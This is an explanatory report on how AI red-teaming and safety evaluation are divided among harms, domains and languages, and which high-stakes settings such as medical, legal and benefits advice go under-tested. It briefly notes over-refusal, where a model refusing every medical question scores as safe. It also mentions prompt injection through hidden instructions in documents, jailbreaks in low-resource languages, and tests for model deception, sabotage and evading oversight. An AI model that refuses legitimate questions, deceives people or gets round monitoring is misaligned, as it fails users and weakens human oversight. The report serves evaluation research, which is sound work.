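# How AI red-teaming effort is divided among domains, and which high-stakes settings are neglected

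## What red teaming is and what it means for a domain to be neglected

AI red teaming is structured adversarial probing of an AI system to find harmful or failing behaviour. People can do this by typing requests and changing their approach until the system does something it should not. Software can do it faster. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use red teaming to check whether a model will help with weapons, leak private data, produce violent content, give false advice or fail in many other ways. Because nobody has time to test everything, every exercise covers some fields of use, languages and kinds of user and leaves out others.

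The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending "red teams" against classified computer systems. A red team in computer security has a fairly clear goal, which is to break into a system, but it is much less clear what would count as breaking into a chatbot.

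### Red teaming and its neighbours

Suppose a company wants to evaluate, or systematically assess, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It could run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every model, such as five hundred pharmacy questions with an answer key. It could hire an auditor to formally review how the chatbot performs or whether the company follows its own procedures and the law. It could run a user trial, letting a few hundred patients use the chatbot and watching what they do with it. A red team also evaluates the chatbot, but its members deliberately look for wrong answers. They might follow up on a shaky reply, or leave out a fact that a pharmacist would ask for and see whether the chatbot asks for it.

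In practice, red teaming is often hard to distinguish from benchmarking. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, of which 18 could run tests directly. Most of those 18 run a prepared list of prompts through a fixed sequence of steps, much as a benchmark does. More than half use another AI model to judge the answers, and none explicitly provides for human scoring. The result is often an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that the judge counts as having produced a harmful output. A developer can therefore run one of these tools overnight and truthfully report that it has red-teamed its model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how far such rates can be compared, also finds that automation makes red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking.

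Red teaming has no agreed standard. When CSET brought together people from universities, government and companies in December 2024, they acknowledged that the field had no best practices. Most thought that red teaming has to involve adversarial methods, though some red-teamers and researchers dispute even that. Majumdar and colleagues want it to be a far broader critical-thinking exercise that starts before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

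Several organisations have since published or begun drafting guidance. The security community OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) in October, with an eight-phase method for models, applications and AI agents. The American standards agency NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft vocabulary of attacks and defences. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a technical specification for red teaming in April 2025, and a working group has drafted a companion document on text-generating systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's government testing body, the AI Security Institute, says it hopes for best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards" but does not want to impose requirements. For now, a company commits itself to very little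 when it reports that a system was "red-teamed".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, is the broadest official account of what red teaming is good for. It stresses that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, whereas a benchmark is the same for every system. A red team can also consist of people whose professional or lived knowledge of a domain (a field of use such as medicine or finance) lets them recognise dangerous answers in it.

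Red teams may need special access to a model, and they can miss important classes of risk. A red team's findings depend on its members, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools, and researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible. Finding nothing does not mean that the risk is low, because testers often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

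The rarer a harm is, the less a clean test result proves about it. A few hundred trials would almost certainly expose a failure that occurs once in twenty tries, but would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out where the boundary lies and audits eight evaluation suites against it. The suites are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The result applies to adaptive red teaming as well as to benchmarks. However often its attacks succeed, a procedure provides evidence if a safe model and an unsafe one would perform differently under it.

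### Who tests, and what they test

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that most of the people able to do expert red teaming at scale work for the companies that make the models. When a developer tests its own model, this is called first-party testing. Several kinds of groups do third-party testing, which is testing by anyone other than the developer.

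Developers sometimes invite outside specialists to work inside the company, on terms that are still being debated. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies with the most advanced models. The signatories want evaluators that the companies do not own, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. Academics publish their own tests and also work with companies. Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026), for example, describes a Microsoft alliance with universities and regional experts. Governments have set up institutes for this work. Ten belong to an international network, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions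 in AI measurement* (2026), and the members include Kenya and Singapore as well as the United States, Britain and the European Union.

Members of the public sometimes take part in red teaming. In autumn 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence, working with NIST, opened an exercise to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues report that participants had to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Recruiting a broad group of testers therefore does not by itself bring testing to high-stakes settings. A second exercise, with the Singapore government, tested for bias across nine countries and languages, a range that a team inside one company would struggle to match.

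Red teamers may test a model alone or the system built around it, and the choice matters a great deal for how well a domain is tested. A developer releases a general model, which a deployer then builds into a product or service. The deployer might add its own instructions, connect the model to patient records or a booking system, and offer it to people the developer never had in mind. CSET's workshop report finds that most red teaming looks at the model in isolation. That makes sense when time is short, but it cannot reveal failures in how the model interacts with what the deployer has added. Majumdar and colleagues make the same criticism and propose red teaming both the model and the system, with system-level testing continuing from a product's conception to its retirement.

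Deployers are closest to the setting and could fill the gap, but Kennedy and colleagues argue that many are unable or unwilling to, and instead trust that the underlying model is safe enough. The developer cannot foresee every use. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models now underlie applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a single fault can spread through all of them at once. A hospital's chatbot can therefore reach patients without being tested itself, even if the underlying model was tested extensively.

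### Three ways to divide the field

Before testing begins, somebody has to decide on a threat model, which states which harms the team tests for, who causes them, who suffers them and how. CSET gives two examples. In one, attackers try to trick a company's AI assistant into sending them private data. The other involves no attacker: a person with no legal training asks a chatbot about the law, acts on its false answer and gets fined. A red team with only the first threat model could never ask a legal question, because that model includes only harm caused by attackers. Much of what can go wrong in medicine, law or benefits advice involves no malice.

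In principle, red teaming aims for coverage, meaning the share of relevant harms, domains, languages and users that testing has reached. Kennedy and colleagues describe it as a view of the whole "harm surface". One can divide that surface by risk category, which is the kind of harm (false advice, privacy leaks, help with weapons), by domain, or by language and group of users. A model can look thoroughly tested on any one of these dimensions and be untested on the others.

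A woman in Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, who looks after her father might ask a chatbot, in Yoruba, whether he can take a painkiller from the market with his blood-pressure tablets. The developer may have spent months testing the model for false advice, using questions about tax and car repair. It may have had physicians test the model's medical answers, in English, with questions phrased the way physicians phrase them. It may also have hired Yoruba speakers to look for ethnic slurs. The developer can then truthfully list false advice, medicine and Yoruba as tested, although none of its testers has tried a question like hers.

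Ten risk categories, twenty domains and fifty languages would make 10,000 combinations. Testing fifty well-chosen combinations would cover every category, domain and language at least once, but leave the other 9,950 untested. Separating carers from patients or children from adults would add more combinations.

This matters because good behaviour does not always carry over from one combination to another. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language uncommon in its training data, as many low-resource languages are (those with little digital text available for training and testing). They also cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Neither finding is about medication questions in Yoruba, but together they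 are reason enough not to assume that a model found safe in English will be as safe for the woman in Ibadan. Majumdar and colleagues find that most testing still takes place only in English.

### Neglect, and the trouble with measuring effort

A domain is neglected when it receives little testing relative to how many people are exposed and how badly they could be harmed. An untested combination, such as crochet advice in Icelandic, is therefore not necessarily neglected, and a raw count of tests cannot show which domains are. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on legal advice, which ten million people seek from a model, and 200 hours on beekeeping, which fifty thousand people ask about. Legal advice gets five times as many hours in total but one-fortieth as many per person exposed, and a wrong answer about an eviction notice can lead to someone losing their home.

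The people counted as "exposed" must include those who never use the system. Very few users will ever seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but such weapons could harm thousands or millions of people, so a developer can reasonably give them far more testing than their share of conversations would suggest. How much more depends partly on a value judgment about how many wrong doses are as bad as one epidemic. Careful people who disagree about that will draw up different lists of neglected domains from the same data.

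The definition deliberately leaves out probability. Bengio and colleagues define risk in the usual way, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. But nobody has a good estimate of how often a model fails in a domain that nobody has tested, so a definition that required one would work worst in untested domains, where it is most needed.

The top half of the fraction, the amount of testing, is hard to observe. The natural way to measure it would be in money or hours of skilled work, but companies rarely publish either. CSET acknowledges that they have understandable reasons not to disclose their testing, including protecting proprietary data and not showing attackers how a system's defences work. Bengio and colleagues find that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers and deployers test. Even public exercises can be partly undisclosed. Kennedy and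 colleagues describe one held at a security conference in October 2024 but do not name its US government partner.

Researchers therefore count what they can see, and each count is off in its own way.

- **Evaluation reports** show what a developer chose to publish. One sentence may stand for an afternoon or for three months, and tests that the developer keeps secret for security reasons do not appear at all.
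- **Test items** are easy to count and wildly unequal. Software can turn out ten thousand variations on a single question, while a nurse may need a morning to work out one realistic case. By Kaur's reasoning even equal numbers would not mean equal assurance, since a set large enough for a common harm can be useless for a rare one.
- **Academic papers** record what academics found interesting, fundable and possible with the access they had. They miss most of what happens inside companies.
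- **Policy documents** record intentions. A government can name a sector as a priority without testing anything in it, and can test without announcing a policy.

These counts capture little of the testing that deployers do. A clinic that spends a week trying to break its own appointment bot before launch probably won't publish a paper or report, so the counts can make a domain look less tested than it is. They can also overstate the work in a domain when dozens of papers reuse one well-known benchmark and each paper adds to the total.

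## What counts of evaluation reports, benchmarks and papers show

Developers usually publish a report on a model's abilities and testing when they release it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 of these release reports and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Third parties wrote 211 of the later sources, developers wrote 17, and the other 20 came from developers who tested rivals' models alongside their own. The study covers evaluation in general, so benchmark scores and red-teaming exercises count equally.

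The researchers looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups of people, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. All seven are risk categories rather than domains. A red team could not discover the last three by prompting a model, because they concern how a company makes and runs it.

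Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic. A report with nothing on the topic got 0, and a vague line about checking for bias got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2, and a result with enough explanation for a reader to make sense of it got 3. When two annotators scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85%.

### Developers and outsiders

First-party evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The gap remained after Reuel and colleagues controlled for the year, the type of organisation and whether the developer had released the model's weights. The exception was labour, where they found no third-party evaluations.

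The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. A release report gets a 0 for every topic it omits, whereas a third-party source is in the data only because somebody found an evaluation in it. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers, whose authors have to explain their methods. Their published tables allow a fairer comparison. Release reports on their own average 0.56, and about two-thirds of their scores are zeros. Without the zeros, the average is about 1.7. So roughly half the gap comes from topics that developers omit, and the rest from less detailed descriptions of the topics they include.

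For the question of neglect, the omissions matter more than the averages, and they differ a great deal between topics.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
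| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Each outside result covers one model from one source, so a paper that tests ten models adds ten results. Sensitive content is the most common topic for both developers and outside evaluators, and accounts for about half of all outside results. Outside evaluators also make up for some of what developers omit on bias and unequal performance. They do far less on privacy, although five out of six release reports have nothing on it. They can do almost nothing on labour, because only the company knows whom it hired, where and on what terms.

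Developers have also been reporting less on some topics. The average score for bias reporting fell from 1.5 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 for the 22 released in the same quarter of 2024. Environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting also declined within single companies, so an influx of new, less forthcoming developers does not fully explain the fall. Meta described its bias tests well for OPT and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Google and Anthropic show similar declines. The bias average, unlike the environmental one, recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter has only eleven models, so a few thorough reports could have raised it.

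Some results appear too late to help a deployer choosing a model at launch. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, came out a year and a half after the model.

Outside evaluators mostly test American models, followed by Chinese ones. The data include 127 outside results on sensitive content for Google's models and 134 for models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but only one for G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Reuel and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to the models' popularity, and acknowledge that the way they chose models may exaggerate it. Testing popular models makes sense for protecting as many people as possible, but people in one region may rely on a model that is little known elsewhere, and hardly anyone outside the company will have checked it.

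### Why developers drop a topic

Ten interviews in September and October 2025 help explain the omissions. Five interviewees worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil-society group, all in North America or Europe.

One company employee said that bias gets reasonable attention but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often run only if they help the product's adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another called the environment a touchy subject and said companies would rather report nothing about it than look bad.

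The same incentives favour work on sensitive content. A toxic reply embarrasses a company, so toxicity already has a place in corporate risk management, and one interviewee found it easier to define and measure than the other topics. By contrast, researchers lack reliable methods for evaluating privacy and labour, and need a lot of time to design new ones. One non-profit interviewee pointed to a shortage of research staff.

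Developers drop some topics because they cannot test them well and others because they would rather avoid them. Environmental costs belong in the second group, since developers reported them in earlier years. But ten people are too few to represent a whole industry, and "downplay" is ambiguous because a company can test for bias and leave the results out of its report.

Reuel and colleagues excluded joint reports with the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, because subjects such as biosecurity fell outside the study's seven topics. The data therefore cannot show whether developers neglect bias testing in favour of testing for biological weapons risks. The data also do not cover the products that deployers build, so they contain nothing on how a model performs in a clinic or a benefits office. The scores measure disclosure rather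 than quality, so a badly designed bias test gets a 3 if it is fully described, while an excellent unpublished one gets a 0.

### What benchmark questions cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, with the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code lists things a model might be able to do, such as helping with cyberattacks, and ways it might tend to behave, such as discriminating. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each question under every heading that applied. Its choices agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

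On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and 31.2% for unreliable performance. One question can count towards both figures, and each benchmark has equal weight whether it contains 790 questions or 115,700. Only 17 questions in the collection dealt with CBRN weapons and 31 with cyberattacks. None dealt with a model evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, or doing AI research on its own, abilities central to fears of losing control of AI. Prandi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot rely on public benchmarks alone to show that it has assessed systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

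The zero is slightly narrower than it sounds, because 844 questions, or 0.4%, fell under loss of control when the researchers grouped headings into broader risks. That count is hardly more reassuring, since 813 of the questions come under misalignment with human intentions, and most of those are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories.

The hallucination figure, 61.6%, is much less solid and should not be read as a share of anyone's safety effort. More than four-fifths of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a huge collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, which qualify because a wrong answer is a false statement. Developers usually run MMLU to find out how much a model knows, and may not be thinking about safety at all. TruthfulQA, which was written to elicit common falsehoods from models, contributes only 738 questions.

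The counts also depend on the choice of six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues took five of them from the public documentation of large developers, and four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning. They left out SecureBio, a biosecurity benchmark that their own survey of that documentation found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Including it would presumably have raised the count of CBRN questions above 17. They defend their selection by saying that companies cite these tests most often in public, and they acknowledge that companies also arrange more specialised tests, often confidential, with outside evaluators.

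In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues published *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, which assembled 19 public benchmarks for the four systemic risks that the EU Code puts first: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They ran 1,188 items from these benchmarks on 18 models. Public questions on loss of control therefore exist, so the zero in the earlier *Bench-2-CoP* depended on which benchmarks it selected and does not hold for public benchmarks as a whole. The new pipeline does not show whether developers use such questions and publish the results when they release a model.

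Coverage is still uneven, as Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge. Two AI judges both graded 12,039 responses, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 loss of control. (Items with a fixed answer needed no judge, so this is only a rough guide to the balance.)

The pipeline also goes somewhat beyond benchmarking towards red teaming, because it rewords each item and places it in a simulated workplace, with documents and a conversation history, to test whether the model's behaviour changes. Judging each item by its worst response instead of its average one lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100. A model can evidently handle a question safely in one form and badly in another, and anyone who counts that question once as covered would miss this.

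Prandi and colleagues found no questions on AI systems colluding with one another or getting in each other's way, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) looked at 40 agent benchmarks and found nine that deal mainly with safety among several agents. All nine run in a closed test environment with restricted tools. Only two measure usefulness as well as safety, and an agent that did nothing could look very safe on a test that measures safety alone. The nine benchmarks are similar enough that their number overstates the variety of the testing.

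### The gaps of 2024

In an earlier count, reported in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted 314 narrow risk categories from 16 company policies and eight government regulations from the EU, the United States and China. They grouped these into 45 broader categories and checked how many of the 45 were covered by each of three well-regarded safety benchmarks. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23, and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older test sets, covered 32. For 21 of the 45 categories, at most one of the three benchmarks had any questions.

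None of the three benchmarks covered non-consensual nudity, unfair market practices or discouraging people from taking part in democracy. They also left out automated decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions had singled these out.

To fill these gaps, Zeng and colleagues used AI models to help write 5,694 prompts covering all 314 categories, then tested 22 models on them. Automated decision-making was one of the three categories in which models were least likely to refuse. Most models decided whether the person in an invented financial profile should get credit, without warning against using the answer in real life. This fits the suspicion that developers train models against existing tests, although one benchmark is not enough to establish this.

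Advice in regulated industries such as health care, finance and law was also among the three. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that refused every question about medicine would get a perfect score but be useless to someone who needed to know whether to call an ambulance. The researchers accept that refusing everything may not be ideal.

The figure of 21 in 45 is out of date. It described three benchmarks in 2024, and *AIR-BENCH 2024* itself closed most of the gaps by adding questions on every category. The figure is still a useful record of how far the best safety benchmarks of the time were from regulators' concerns.

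### Safety research on high-stakes settings

None of these counts sorts testing by domain. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. In a keyword search of titles and abstracts, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas.

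The "high-stakes" category includes persuasion, misinformation, hallucination and copyright as well as medicine and finance, so the share for medicine or finance alone must be smaller still. Strauss and colleagues suspect commercial motives, because a company has little reason to publish research that makes its own product look bad. They also point out that outside researchers can rarely see how people use a deployed system.

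The percentages measure published research, and red teaming could look quite different. The count leaves out system cards, the reports companies publish with their models, which often describe their red teaming. It also leaves out every hospital, bank and university beyond the chosen six. A keyword search will miss a paper on chest pain that never uses a word on the list. Even so, the sample includes some of the richest and most influential research groups in the field, and if they had made professional settings a priority, some sign of it should have appeared in their abstracts.

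### How red-teaming papers inherit their priorities

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers that red-team text-based models or agents. They were selected from 433 papers found in a June 2025 search of the main conferences and archives for research on language and AI. Of the 76, 53 (69.7%) reuse an existing risk taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm to test for. Four (5.3%) propose a new one, and 19 use none. Five papers develop their own definition of harm and 23 give none. Most of the others take a definition from earlier work or let whichever AI model judges the answers decide what counts as harmful.

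Some papers take their lists of categories from an older dataset, such as a 2017 collection of toxic Wikipedia comments. Others use the acceptable-use policies of Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which mainly list things that customers must not do. A researcher who uses such a policy as a test plan will look hard for misuse, but is less likely to look for ways a model can fail an honest customer.

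AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 harmful requests on subjects such as weapons, hacking and fake news, shows how later research inherits earlier priorities. It is now the most reused dataset among the 76 papers, and SALAD-Bench merged it with seven other sets into a larger benchmark. Researchers have a good reason to reuse it, because a new attack can be compared fairly with an older one only if both are tested on the same requests. But reusing it doesn't require them to decide whether fake news deserves more testing than bad advice about an eviction.

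Bias testing similarly depends on one source. In the collection that Prandi and colleagues examined, the BBQ benchmark supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics and uses a largely Western idea of bias, so any developer's testing that relies on it has the same limits.

Researchers need shared test sets to compare two models or two methods fairly. The 69.7% figure also shows only where the lists of harms came from, and a borrowed list can be broad. The 76 papers are academic work described as red teaming, and Wan and colleagues warn that they may have missed industry reports, preprints and studies that use other terms. Still, if one paper in twenty proposes a new list of harms, researchers will be slow to notice new uses of chatbots.

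### How a judge can hide a risk category

Even when a test covers a harm, the scoring can miss it. To show this, Wan and colleagues ran the AdvBench requests on two open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with two attack methods. They gave the same responses to eight judges from the 76 papers. One judge only checks for stock refusal phrases, three are classifiers (software trained to flag harmful text), and four are sets of instructions for GPT-4o. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and found 48 harmful.

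OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of the 48, 23 of which were answers to requests for misinformation, a category the classifier does not have. A team using it as a judge could truthfully write that its tests included fake news, and report a low attack success rate, even though the classifier could not recognise the harm. Anyone who later counted the test items would count misinformation as covered.

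The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 harmful answers that Llama 3 gave to misinformation requests, which made Llama 3 look more robust. OpenAI's classifier made the other model look more robust, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels differed little between the models.

This experiment was small, with English requests from one dataset, two ageing models and one human annotator, but the annotator's difficulties are still informative. Someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history or geography of an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible. A wrong drug dose or filing deadline would pose the same problem. The people and software that judge most red teaming are therefore likely to undercount harm in domains where spotting errors takes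 specialist knowledge.

### What counting can show about effort

Counting is harder because most safety benchmarks don't state what they leave out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that only 72 spell out their blind spots. They found that 170 test only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, while another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, for example by red teaming. Adding more questions of the usual kind would therefore improve the measurement of harms that somebody has already thought of, but reveal very little about other harms.

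The totals also don't measure how much harm is at stake. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 mainly report the share of answers that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. The totals also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues, for example, combine one model's refusal rates with the frequency of each subject in a collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, but hateful and toxic requests are nearly three times as common. These figures imply an unrefused request about self-harm in roughly one of every 90,000 conversations, and a hateful or toxic one in every 15,000. The calculation doesn't account for severity, and a single answer about self-harm may do far more damage.

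A count is most reliable when it is zero. Large counts need interpreting because test items are so unequal, but zero questions represent zero effort however they are weighted, provided the researchers searched in the right places. *Bench-2-CoP* shows how easily researchers can search in the wrong ones. Changes within one company are also fairly reliable evidence. When Meta stops describing a test it used to describe in detail, differences between companies cannot explain the change, although Meta may still be running the test privately.

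None of these studies recorded the hours or money spent on testing. They are good evidence that developers publish little on privacy and labour, that researchers borrow most of their lists of harms, and that outsiders concentrate on famous models. They cannot show whether a developer spends more time testing medical advice than legal advice, or whether it tests either with the people who will rely on the answers.

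## How developers choose what to test, and the case for concentrating on catastrophic harm

Counts of published tests do not show how a company chose those tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has organised red teaming by outsiders since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The paper covers how OpenAI thinks about priorities but gives no hours or budgets by area, so readers can learn little from it about what the company spends on each.

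### How OpenAI picks its test areas

OpenAI starts with a threat model. Staff consider signs in early results that a new model has become more capable, subjects that have caused problems under the company's content policies, the context of the release, and how they expect people to use the product. Ideally, they then give each area a starting question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

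Some of these inputs are much more likely than others to lead developers to test everyday advice, and expected use is the most likely to put benefits advice on the list. Early results draw attention to whatever is improving fastest, so a model that has been mediocre at housing law for three years will not stand out. Problems with content policies mostly involve things a model should refuse to do, and a polite answer with the wrong appeal deadline probably breaks no content rule.

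Internal teams generally make the first list of areas to test, because they see the early results and know how the company developed the model. Outside red-teamers can then narrow the list or add to it, but the company has recruited them with that list in mind. A virologist may well suggest a better question about viruses, but is much less likely to notice that the company hasn't recruited a welfare adviser.

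OpenAI's red-teaming priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI was more concerned with misleading images and biased depictions of people. The difference makes sense because an image generator is little use to a hacker but can produce a fake photograph of a politician.

Ahmad and colleagues include medicine and law in an appendix of areas a red team might cover, though neither is among the GPT-4 priorities they give as examples. The suggested questions are the same for both fields: what the model can and cannot do in the field, whether it has become more overconfident, and whether it invents more citations. These are sensible questions, but invented citations mainly endanger people who will cite them, such as lawyers, while a tenant facing eviction is more likely to be hurt by a model that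 never asks which country they live in.

An early choice about what to test can affect testing for years, because OpenAI turns some of what red-teamers find into automated tests. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these subjects, staff had GPT-4 write many more requests like the red-teamers' own, then used the larger set to test the system again. This gets more out of red-teaming, which is expensive. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that less wealthy organisations may be unable to do it at scale. But an area that had no red-teamers has no examples to build on, so its testing can fall further behind with each new model.

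### The harms that safety frameworks single out

Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its competitors would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a low score doesn't show that a company tests little.

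Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks tend to concentrate on harms chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for the other two. These ratings help determine which safeguards the company must have in place.

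The law reinforces this focus. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice also requires a framework from developers that sign it. These companies must therefore put something in writing about catastrophic risks, even if they have not considered everyday advice.

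OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set five conditions for tracking an ability closely. The harm it could lead to must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's framework of the same year had a similar list.

A chatbot could plausibly help somebody make a biological weapon. It could also give a disabled man the wrong deadline for challenging a refused benefit, causing him to lose the chance to appeal. The second harm is easier to measure, because the deadline is written down and a tester can check the answer in a minute. OpenAI cannot measure weapon-making directly, so it tests related skills instead, such as whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It set provisional danger thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside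 experts, and acknowledged that this was difficult.

The benefits case is unlikely to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which was thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If 200,000 people each lost $2,000 to the same kind of mistake, the total would be $400 million, hundreds of times below the financial threshold. The harm would also be hard to count as net new, since people got deadlines wrong long before chatbots, often because relatives or out-of-date websites misinformed them.

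It is less clear whether the case meets the last condition. The loss is not instantaneous, and it is not always permanent, because a tribunal can sometimes hear a late appeal and restore the money. But if the man has been evicted in the meantime, he may never get his home back. OpenAI wrote the condition with harm to society in mind, however, and at that scale most mistakes about benefits can be corrected.

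Help with weapons meets all five conditions if the model gives people an ability they lacked. The conditions are a reasonable way to choose the few dangers that should determine a model's safeguards, but using them to divide a whole testing budget would leave nothing for harms that are common, moderately serious and familiar. OpenAI does not use them that way, and it tests for many harms outside its three tracked categories.

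### Where OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers both catastrophic and everyday harms, but most of the outside testers it names worked on catastrophic ones. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, tested prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document redirect an AI agent. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for sabotage and for signs that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

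SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the organisation's tests for biological misuse and refers to its earlier assessment of GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether the models could break into a realistic company network without help. The table combines red teaming with other forms of evaluation because the testers used both.

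| Subject of the tests | Outside testers named | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Cyberattacks | AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra |
| Deception and sabotage | AISI, Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra |
| How easily others can monitor its reasoning | AISI | GPT-6 Astra |
| Health questions | None | GPT-6 Astra |
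| Long conversations about mental health and self-harm | None | GPT-6 Astra |
| Safety of users under 18 | None | GPT-6 Astra |
| Factual errors | None | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI did test this subject in other ways, despite the "None". It ran the model on HealthBench, a public benchmark of health questions, and on a second version for clinicians. For mental health, it used software that simulated difficult users over long conversations, which is closer to red teaming. Its tests for under-18s drew on some of the hardest examples from real use and covered six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

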